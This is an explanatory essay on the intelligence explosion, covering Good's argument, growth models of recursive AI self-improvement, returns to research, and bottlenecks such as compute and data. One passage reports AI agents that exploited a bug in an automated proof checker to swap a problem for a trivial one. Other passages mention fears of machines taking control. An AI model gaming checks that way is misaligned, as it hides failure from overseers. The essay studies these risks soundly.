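# The intelligence explosion: optimistic and risk-focused views, and why many have thought it too distant to plan for

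## What an intelligence explosion is, and the three disputes about it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) that would follow if AI systems could build better AI systems. Each improved system would speed up work on the next, so years of ordinary progress might take months or less. Some people expect this to cure every known disease and end poverty. Others fear human extinction, or a loss of control in which nobody can correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems. For decades, many researchers and officials took neither side because the possibility seemed too remote or too speculative to plan for.

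### Good's argument

The idea owes its name and its usual form to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in the Second World War. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces an early version to 1959, but the text that people quote came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", and reasoned from there. In steps, the argument goes like this:

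1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, which outdoes every person at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
3. The ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer of machines than any person.
4. People designed this machine. A better designer can produce a better design, so the machine can design one that surpasses itself.
5. The new machine is a better designer again. Step 4 applies to it, then to its successor, and so on.

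I. J. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 4 is a later addition. Good asserted without explanation that the machine could design better ones, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the reason in *The Singularity*. Chalmers also rewrote the argument as three premises, so that a doubter has to say which one is false. The premises are that there will be AI at the level of an average human, that AI more intelligent than the cleverest person will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. Chalmers pictures superintelligence as at least as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. He sets generous timescales, allowing "centuries" for human-level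 AI and "decades" for each further step. Each premise also assumes that there are no "defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination or active prevention. A worldwide ban on the research would therefore stop the explosion without refuting the argument.

Current writers mostly start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field, and "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A "hard" takeoff differs from a "soft" one only in speed, according to LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion*.

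Good's argument about cost implies that progress would not naturally stop at the human level. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had joked that nobody would bother to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a book extract by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, gives Good's reply. Good granted that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a poor investment, but thought that for about double the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent, which anyone able to afford the ordinary machine could probably afford too.

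The main gap in the argument, though, is that its steps leave out how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Machines could keep getting better for ever while the improvements shrank. If the first gain were 10 per cent and each later gain were half the one before, no machine in the series would ever be even a quarter better than the first. Each redesign might also take longer than the last. "Unquestionably" is therefore stronger than the premises allow. Growth models and measurement are needed to find out whether the gains grow or shrink, because pure reasoning about designers cannot settle it.

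### The loop, the explosion and the singularity

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly, including cases where progress doesn't accelerate, where people still do almost all of the work, or where the gains soon fizzle out.

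The word "self" in "self-improvement" misleads many readers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, which doesn't imply that the machine has a self. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through a research system made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so no single program has to rewrite its own code.

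Some writers use the term much more narrowly. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves it for an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds: "We are not there yet." Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference alone, because in the broad sense the loop has been running weakly for years, while in Anthropic's sense it had not begun. Ord's examples of the broad sense include AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022.

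In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) borrow a distinction between weak self-improvement, where a system performs better within a fixed method and the returns diminish, and strong self-improvement, where the system gets better at improving itself. They place virtually all of today's language models in the weak class and point out that many experimental loops level off after a few rounds. They also cite the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that below some critical complexity, machines that build machines would produce ones simpler than themselves, while above it the process could become "explosive". But the experiments they review mostly concern models that revise their own answers, prompts or code. A laboratory full of people and AI agents is a different and more capable loop, so a plateau in these experiments is only modest evidence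 that the laboratory's progress would level off too.

In an intelligence explosion, the loop would accelerate AI progress enough to compress years of advances into months or less. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the possibility in nearly those terms. The loop can exist without causing an explosion. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that even a few generations of AI that are measurably better at improving AI would not prove that an explosion was under way, because the gains have to keep compounding.

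"Singularity" has two largely unrelated meanings. In futurist writing, it means a change so fast that nobody can foresee life after it. Von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, and made superhuman intelligence the essence of the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

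In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite at a finite time. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose computer speeds double every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the work of speeding them up. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, after which the speed in the model is infinite.

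Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Physical limits, or the minimum time it takes to make a new chip, would limit growth first, and the model would no longer fit. Even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did most to popularise the word, thought infinite knowledge in a finite world would be hard to explain. So an objection to infinities does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because a curve that eventually flattens may still rise very far first.

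### Software and hardware

Ord lists several parts of AI development that the loop can pass through. AI could make the next model cheaper to train or more capable. It could also adjust its own weights, the numbers a model learns in training, or improve its harness, the surrounding program that gives the model tools and instructions. All of this is software and can run on computers that a laboratory already owns.

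AI could also design better chips for existing factories to make, or develop new tools and processes for making faster chips. Chips with better designs still have to be made and installed. New processes also need new equipment and perhaps new factories, which require construction and electricity.

One company could start a software-driven explosion inside its own data centres, without a supplier's cooperation and with little for outsiders to notice. An explosion that depended on hardware would involve many firms and a lot of construction, and would probably leave more time to react. But the software loop may be more fragile, because better code alone will not sustain it for long if research needs ever more computing power for experiments.

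Accounts also differ on what grows. Chalmers separates an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster but not better, and shows that either could occur alone. Some recent models track the efficiency of AI rather than its intelligence. As AI becomes more efficient, the same computers can do more work, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". A million tireless researchers of ordinary talent would not be a superintelligence, but they might be enough to accelerate AI research. Ord treats such models as something of a lower bound, because these workers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

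### Three disputes

People disagree about whether an intelligence explosion can happen, whether it would be good or bad, and whether it is near enough to plan for. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the field as split over its possibility, risks and timelines. People tend to confuse these questions in conversation. For example, one person might say that superintelligence could kill everyone and another reply that it is decades away, and both think they have disagreed even though both claims could be true.

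On whether an explosion is possible, the sceptical *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls it "an elegant theoretical possibility that has never been observed in practice". That was a fair description of the record, but it is weaker as an argument against the possibility, since nobody had built the machine that Good's reasoning starts from. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio argues more specifically that recent gains are largest on tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that it does not follow that models are also learning to choose research questions or to abandon a failed approach. His doubt is about present methods, so a person could share it and still accept Good's argument about some future machine.

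The dispute about outcome is between the optimistic view that an explosion would probably turn out well for people and the risk-focused view that it carries a serious chance of catastrophe and needs preparation. Someone could hold both views, for example by putting the chance of disaster at one in ten.

The dispute about timing concerns both when an intelligence explosion might happen and whether to plan for it now. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He still argued that even a small chance of an explosion was reason to think about how to influence it. He therefore rejected the too-distant view, which holds that the matter is too remote or speculative to deserve planning now. How near an explosion must be to justify planning depends on how long the preparations take.

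When a takeoff starts is also a separate question from how fast it goes, since a fast one could be a century away and a slow one could already have begun. Turing said in 1951, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He expected machines to take control "at some stage", but gave no year in that passage.

Good's views show that the answers are independent. In 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he expected one by 2000. In 1998, in a biographical note for a computing award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Barrat, who got a copy of the note from Good's former assistant, had until then counted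 Good among the optimists. Good had reversed his view of the outcome without giving up the idea of an explosion. His date was wrong, which counts against him as a forecaster but does not affect steps 1 to 5.

Other combinations of views are just as coherent. Kurzweil, another of Barrat's optimists, predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030, and he expected it to be benign. Someone else might think such machines are three centuries away but certain to destroy us. Evaluators also treat these questions separately. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

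### Where AI stands, and what the evidence can settle

As of December 2026, AI writes most of Anthropic's code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI's help. That is well short of an explosion, and no AI system has yet designed and built its own successor unaided.

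Different kinds of evidence bear on different disputes. Growth theory helps settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible by giving the conditions under which the loop would speed up or die away, but it can't give a date until someone measures the quantities in its equations. Measurements of AI doing AI research supply some of those quantities, so they bear on both possibility and timing. They are almost useless for judging whether the result would be good. The evidence on that question consists of arguments about what very capable systems would do and who would control them, and observations of how systems already in use behave. The observations are firmer evidence than the arguments, but they come from much weaker systems than the ones in question.

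Surveys cover all three disputes, but they record opinion, which is only as reliable as the respondents' judgement. Scored forecasts help assess that judgement because they show who has been right before and in which direction people usually err. Official documents are good evidence of what institutions took seriously and when, but not of whether they were right. Experiments on human judgement can show that people neglect distant dangers for bad reasons, but not whether a particular danger is real.

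## Growth models: when self-improvement would accelerate and when it would fade

Good's argument leaves out how much better each machine is than the last and how long it takes to build. Growth models put numbers on both. The simplest is a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the capability of AI, or its efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The constant k sets the overall speed, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly progress depends on AI's current level. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1), which is the yearly gain as a share of the present level. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If p is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If p is above 1, the rate rises with A, and A becomes infinite at a finite date.

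The table compares four values of p. In every row, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100 per cent a year.

| p | Type of growth | Growth rate after 4 years | A after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 20% a year | 5 |
| 0.8 | Slower than exponential | 56% a year | 19 |
| 1 | Exponential | 100% a year | 55 |
| 1.2 | Hyperbolic, infinite after 5 years | 500% a year | 3,125 |

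When p is below 1, A keeps rising forever, but its growth rate fades. With p at 0.8, A takes 20 years instead of four to reach 3,125.

### From Jones's equation to AI research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces ideas, and many recent models of AI research start from it:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate the same researchers can achieve by about a quarter. With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore fades whenever β is above zero. Jones argued that the real economy had grown steadily because the number of researchers had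 kept rising.

AI changes this because the research can produce more researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research, and let A stand for efficiency, the amount of work AI does with a given amount of computing power. The AI workforce is then computing power times efficiency, or L = CA. Ord puts this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this reduces to the first equation, with p = 1 + λ − β. The growing AI workforce adds λ to the exponent, and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also assumes constant computing power and AI labour proportional to the level of software.

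### Returns to research effort

Most of this literature reports a different number, the returns to research effort, r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it in its supplement as r = λ/β. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the effort needed for the next doubling, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the workforce grows more slowly than the effort needed, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

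Both r and p pass 1 when λ equals β. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, note that some researchers write this condition as a fraction and others as a sum. (Ord confusingly uses r for the exponent p.) r shows whether progress would accelerate, but p is needed to work out how quickly. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 1.5 but lowers p to 1.1, and the acceleration takes twice as long.

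For the economy as a whole, returns to research look poor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, based on data for 1930 to 2015, which makes r about 0.3. Feedback that weak would fade on its own. Yet by the same paper's calculations, a rapidly growing supply of AI researchers could raise the level of technology about fiftyfold in a decade, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. So even with r below 1, too low for self-sustaining acceleration, technology could advance enormously while something else, such as the building of more computers, keeps enlarging the workforce.

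### What the estimates rest on

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are hard to measure.

The estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models as a stand-in for research effort. They measured output with existing estimates of how fast software in each field had become more efficient. Their central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the interval for language models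 excludes values below 1.

The language-model figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Paper counts for one field miss ideas borrowed from another. For example, language models commonly use "residual connections", which owe much to work in computer vision. The output data are also thin, with one average growth rate for each field instead of a yearly series. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff, computing budget and research spending from 2022 to 2025. These inputs give an r of just under 1 if labour and computing power are weighted by the company's spending on each.

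The estimate of r could be too low or too high. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. But Chan and colleagues point out that computing power was growing rapidly throughout the period, and some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have needed that extra computing power. If so, the true r is lower than the estimate.

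Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, obtains 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, and lists an earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. Chess has the best output data of these fields, because the ratings of chess programs form a continuous record. Its central estimate is below 1, which is a reason for caution about the others, though a chess engine is a poor stand-in for a language model.

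### How soon progress would be ten times faster

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 again, and growth starting at 100 per cent a year, the growth rate after t years is 1/(1 − 0.2t) times its starting value. After one year it is 1.25 times as high, which observers could easily mistake for an unusually good year. It reaches twice its starting value after two and a half years and ten times after four and a half, by which point A has risen by a factor of 100,000. The model diverges at five years.

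Chan and colleagues get to a tenfold pace much sooner, in about a year and a half. They average the central estimates from the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each further doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take 17 months.

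Their r is about 1.39, lower than the 1.5 in the first example, yet growth reaches the tenfold pace in a third of the time. Most of the difference comes from the larger gap between λ and β, which is 0.39 instead of 0.2. The rest comes from faster growth at the start.

That gap is the weak part of the calculation. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply their progress by 2.6, but duplicated work should keep the multiple at two or below. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and explain that the two exponents cannot be estimated separately from the data, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. If we keep the ratio and the 4.5-month doubling but set λ to 1, reaching the tenfold pace takes about two years. With λ at 0.6, it takes about three. All of these figures start from the day AI does all the research, and they assume that r stays constant and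 nothing else slows progress.

### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

In an equation with a fixed power of A, any growth faster than exponential runs to infinity at a finite date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Ord's main contribution is to show that this comes from the choice of formula. Consider instead

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date.

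This growth is no slower in practice. If it again starts at 100 per cent a year, A goes from 2.7 to about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after 2.3 years, about half the time it took with p = 1.2, which does have an asymptote. Whether a curve has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how soon growth would become unmanageable.

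The equation could describe a research community in which each AI researcher gains a little from everyone else's work, so that individual output rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Kurzweil gave the same justification for this form, and found it more plausible than a power above 1 because it avoids the asymptote. But the equation would no longer hold if researchers duplicated even a little of each other's work, or if ideas became slightly harder to find. Growth of this kind would therefore have little practical importance if continuous equations captured everything relevant.

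### Why generation time matters

AI development moves in steps, however, because each system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time, and his second result is that an asymptote is impossible unless this time shrinks towards zero.

If every generation takes six months, twenty fit into a decade. Each can be far better than the last, and growth can be much faster than exponential, but a finite number of finite improvements never adds up to infinity. If instead each generation takes half as long as the one before (6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on), infinitely many generations take only 12 months in total, and A becomes infinite within that year even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount.

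The first mathematical models of the subject were already based on shrinking cycles. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations. In the first, the community of computer scientists, which is partly artificial, grows with AI spending multiplied by computing power per dollar. In the second, computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of that community. In Jones's terms this is λ = 1 and β = 0, with no duplicated work and no shortage of ideas, which is about as favourable as assumptions can be. Solomonoff started with computing prices that halved every four years. If each year's spending could initially buy machines equal to a tenth of the human computer science community, the equations reached infinity in about 11 years.

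Solomonoff did not believe the infinity would occur. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years.

In work from 1999 and 2003 that Ord describes, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that much weaker progress would be enough. If speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation of machines works a hundred times as fast as the first and the twentieth four hundred times, the generation times add up to a finite total. If the tenth works only ten times as fast and the twentieth twenty times, each generation is still shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit.

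Ord generalizes this in a theorem. Growth has an asymptote exactly when the generation times sum to a finite total and the improvements sum to an infinite one. Even enormous improvements cannot produce an asymptote if generation times shrink too slowly.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if it did nothing else. Better training methods take months to develop, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He therefore sketches an explosion in which growth accelerates while the generations get shorter, settles into a very fast exponential once they can shrink no further, and then levels off as the AI nears some limit on its abilities.

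Growth in the middle stage could still be extreme. If each generation doubled A and none could take less than a month, A would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. With six-month generations, it would grow fourfold. Ord adds that even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would produce a decade of progress every year.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate how much delay matters. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons emerged late and the chain could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same multiple on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers this as a simple starting case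 and denies that AI must behave like uranium. The example shows that two processes can both be above the threshold for self-sustaining growth and still leave very different amounts of time to react.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a separate model. The model uses the ratio of how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity to how much harder further progress becomes. If the ratio is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. If it is 2, for example, more money and researchers can push that growth towards a doubling every cycle but no further, so faster growth would require shorter cycles. Burtsev also shows that companies that learn enough from one another can cross the threshold together, even if none of them is above it alone.

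### More workers or better ones

In most of these models, A is efficiency, so they describe Ord's "labour explosion", in which more and more AI researchers do work of the same quality. Ho and Whitfill illustrate the limitation by pointing out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

Modellers have reason to prefer efficiency because intelligence has no agreed scale. Ord's example is chess, where the standard ratings are logarithms of a player's underlying strength. If a program's rating rises steadily, its improvement is linear in rating (p = 0) but exponential in strength (p = 1). An asymptote remains under that change of scale, but it may not under others. For instance, if an AI's average time between mistakes goes to infinity, it has merely stopped making mistakes on that type of task.

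Tadepalli tries to bring capability back in by defining it as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is then how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks and the AI workforce never grows. In the model, an explosion can happen before automation is complete, while the share of tasks left to people is still shrinking towards zero.

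Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return of 1.07 by comparing AI that became about 2.5 times as efficient each year with company staff that grew about 2.4-fold. The capability return is much higher, at 3.45, though its range of 0.60 to 8.22 also includes values below 1. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, 49 per cent of the draws produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 per cent chance, because the ranges reflect disagreement among published estimates. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws. Measuring how fast AI is becoming more efficient would do the most to settle the matter, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

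### What the equations take for granted

All the dates above depend on the exponents staying constant while A rises by many orders of magnitude. Economists fitted Jones's equation to economies growing by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. The equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Limited computing power, limited data and tasks that resist automation could each lower the returns too. Ho and Whitfill suggest that a fixed supply of computing power for experiments might bring all their estimates below 1.

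A few years of measurements cannot remove this problem. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the process very quickly until the parts it can't improve account for most of the cost. During a spurt, the measured feedback would be above the threshold. More generally, Ord argues that returns over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote, because an asymptote depends on the whole curve. He still counts them as evidence, and they are more useful for the practical question of whether progress is about to speed up greatly.

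In these models, Good's explosion requires an r above 1. Below that, the loop fades even when AI does all the work. The economy's r is about 0.3, but researchers' estimates for AI include values above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use a growth model to estimate roughly how close AI progress is to accelerating by itself. They measure AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In their model, this acceleration would begin if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Based on the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents came into use, and they find signs that it is rising.

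## Evidence on what could slow or stop the acceleration

In the growth models, progress depends mainly on how many researchers there are and how hard ideas are to find. Actual AI research also needs computing power, training data and time, and some of its tasks may still require people. A shortage of any of these could slow or stop the acceleration, even if the returns to research effort, r, were otherwise high enough to sustain it.

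### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company's AI workforce grew a hundredfold while its stock of chips stayed the same, each AI researcher would have a hundredth of the computing power to experiment with. A bigger workforce might design experiments better and discard bad ideas earlier, but it would still need computing power to test the remaining ideas.

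Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing computing power, so research effort can grow without limit on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights on labour and computing power, even infinitely many researchers would only double research effort. If σ is exactly 1, research effort has no upper limit, but r has to be multiplied by labour's weight in research. If that weight is a half, an r of 1.5 becomes 0.75, and the acceleration fades.

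*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* is an attempt to estimate σ. Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 observations, one per company per year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of staff and research computing changed as wages and computing prices changed.

The baseline version gives a σ of 2.58, so labour substitutes easily for computing power and a software-driven explosion looks possible. The other version, which counts the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

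The results differ because they use different measures of the price of computing. Over the period, companies shifted spending from wages to computing. The baseline version uses the price of raw computing power, which was falling sharply relative to wages, so companies seem to have been switching to computing because it was getting cheaper. The other version uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models were growing so fast. By that measure, companies were spending more on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

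So the choice between the two depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reports that, in practitioners' experience, many ideas that do well in small tests scale poorly. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and could get better at it with more research.

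The data are too weak to decide between the two values of σ. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In their version based on near-frontier experiments, this assumption keeps the number of possible experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed the same, but if it changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. An easier option is to ask research managers how much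 faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Computing power could also limit progress after the experiments are over, because some better algorithms only help in large training runs. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues also present an extreme model in which better algorithms stop raising capability once they have outgrown the computing power available for training.

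In the longer run, companies can buy more chips with the money AI earns. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This loop is slower because it depends on manufacturing and construction, which local opposition can block. In the first three months of 2026, such opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects. If research needs more computing power to advance, an intelligence explosion could go no faster than that capacity can be built.

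### Training data

Language models learn largely from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Experts can write demonstrations for models to copy, but would struggle to demonstrate what they cannot do themselves.

Developers increasingly have models generate training data. A model trained on its own raw output eventually stops improving and can even get worse, so the data have to be better than what the model would ordinarily produce. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, produced better data by searching ahead through possible moves. It then trained its network on the results, which improved the next search. In mathematics and coding, language models make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that a computer confirms as correct.

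This method suits AI research well, because an agent can change some training code, run it and measure the result. It suits biology much less, because feedback from living things is slow, noisy and expensive. Data shortages might therefore make an intelligence explosion uneven across fields. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop in AI research requires only the narrow ones, so it could speed up while progress on messier problems stayed slow.

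The quality of machine-generated data depends on how well they are checked. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, calls this the "evaluation problem" and describes a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some of the other agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. A self-improvement loop that relied on such a checker could keep raising scores without producing better AI.

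The same report raises a deeper worry, the "abstraction barrier". A model trained only on science from before Newton would have lacked calculus and the concept of universal gravitation, and it seems unlikely to have been able to reason its way to general relativity. If AI has to form new concepts from raw observation, it may have to wait for physical experiments, as people do. This is a thought experiment rather than a finding. DeepMind replies that large groups of AIs might go far beyond human ability even if each member stayed near it.

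### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI does 90 per cent of a 100-day job a hundred times faster, and people do the rest at the old speed. The job now takes 10 days of human work and 0.9 days of AI work, so it is only about nine times faster overall. An infinitely fast AI would raise that to ten. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) uses the same arithmetic to argue that a single component that is hard to improve can hold up self-improvement.

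The limit moves as automation continues, though:

| Share of work that AI does | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

Going from zero to 90 per cent gives a ninefold speed-up. The next nine percentage points multiply that by more than five, so they add more speed than the first 90.

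This arithmetic also assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Tadepalli derives a more general ceiling. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, unlimited computing power can raise research capacity to at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what people could manage alone, where σ now measures how far more of one task can make up for less of another. With α at 90 per cent and σ close to zero, the ceiling is about ten, as before. With σ at 0.5, it is a hundred, because abundant simulation, for example, can partly replace scarce human judgement.

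Economists disagree about whether AI would make economic growth explode. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), some studies find that the sectors hardest to improve keep growth bounded even when AI generates ideas, a "weak links" argument that Charles Jones emphasises. Others find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on how quickly the share of work left to people shrinks. If tasks come in fixed proportions and that share halves every year, the ceiling on output doubles every year, which is steady exponential growth. For the ceiling's growth rate to increase, the human share has to fall by a larger proportion each year.

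Evidence on the pace is indirect. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading companies are close to having AI carry out all of their research work, which would leave people mostly choosing directions and catching mistakes. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied the wider labour market, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found broad, continuous progress, with few abrupt jumps in narrow areas. If this continues, leading models would complete most such tasks with 88 to 97 per cent success by 2030.

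That makes it seem less likely that a large group of tasks will always require humans. But the standard was "minimally sufficient quality", and a system that fails between 3 and 12 per cent of the time still needs somebody to find the failures. Nobody has good data on which AI research tasks will take longest to automate.

### Processes that take a fixed time

Some work takes the same amount of time no matter how many researchers are available. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each new generation needed its own three-month training run and everything else were instantaneous, a company could produce only four generations a year.

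Developers have two ways around this. They can keep improving an existing model after its main training, and they can use more efficient methods to reach a given capability with a shorter training run. The second helps only if they use the efficiency gain to save time rather than to train a bigger model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either approach could help.

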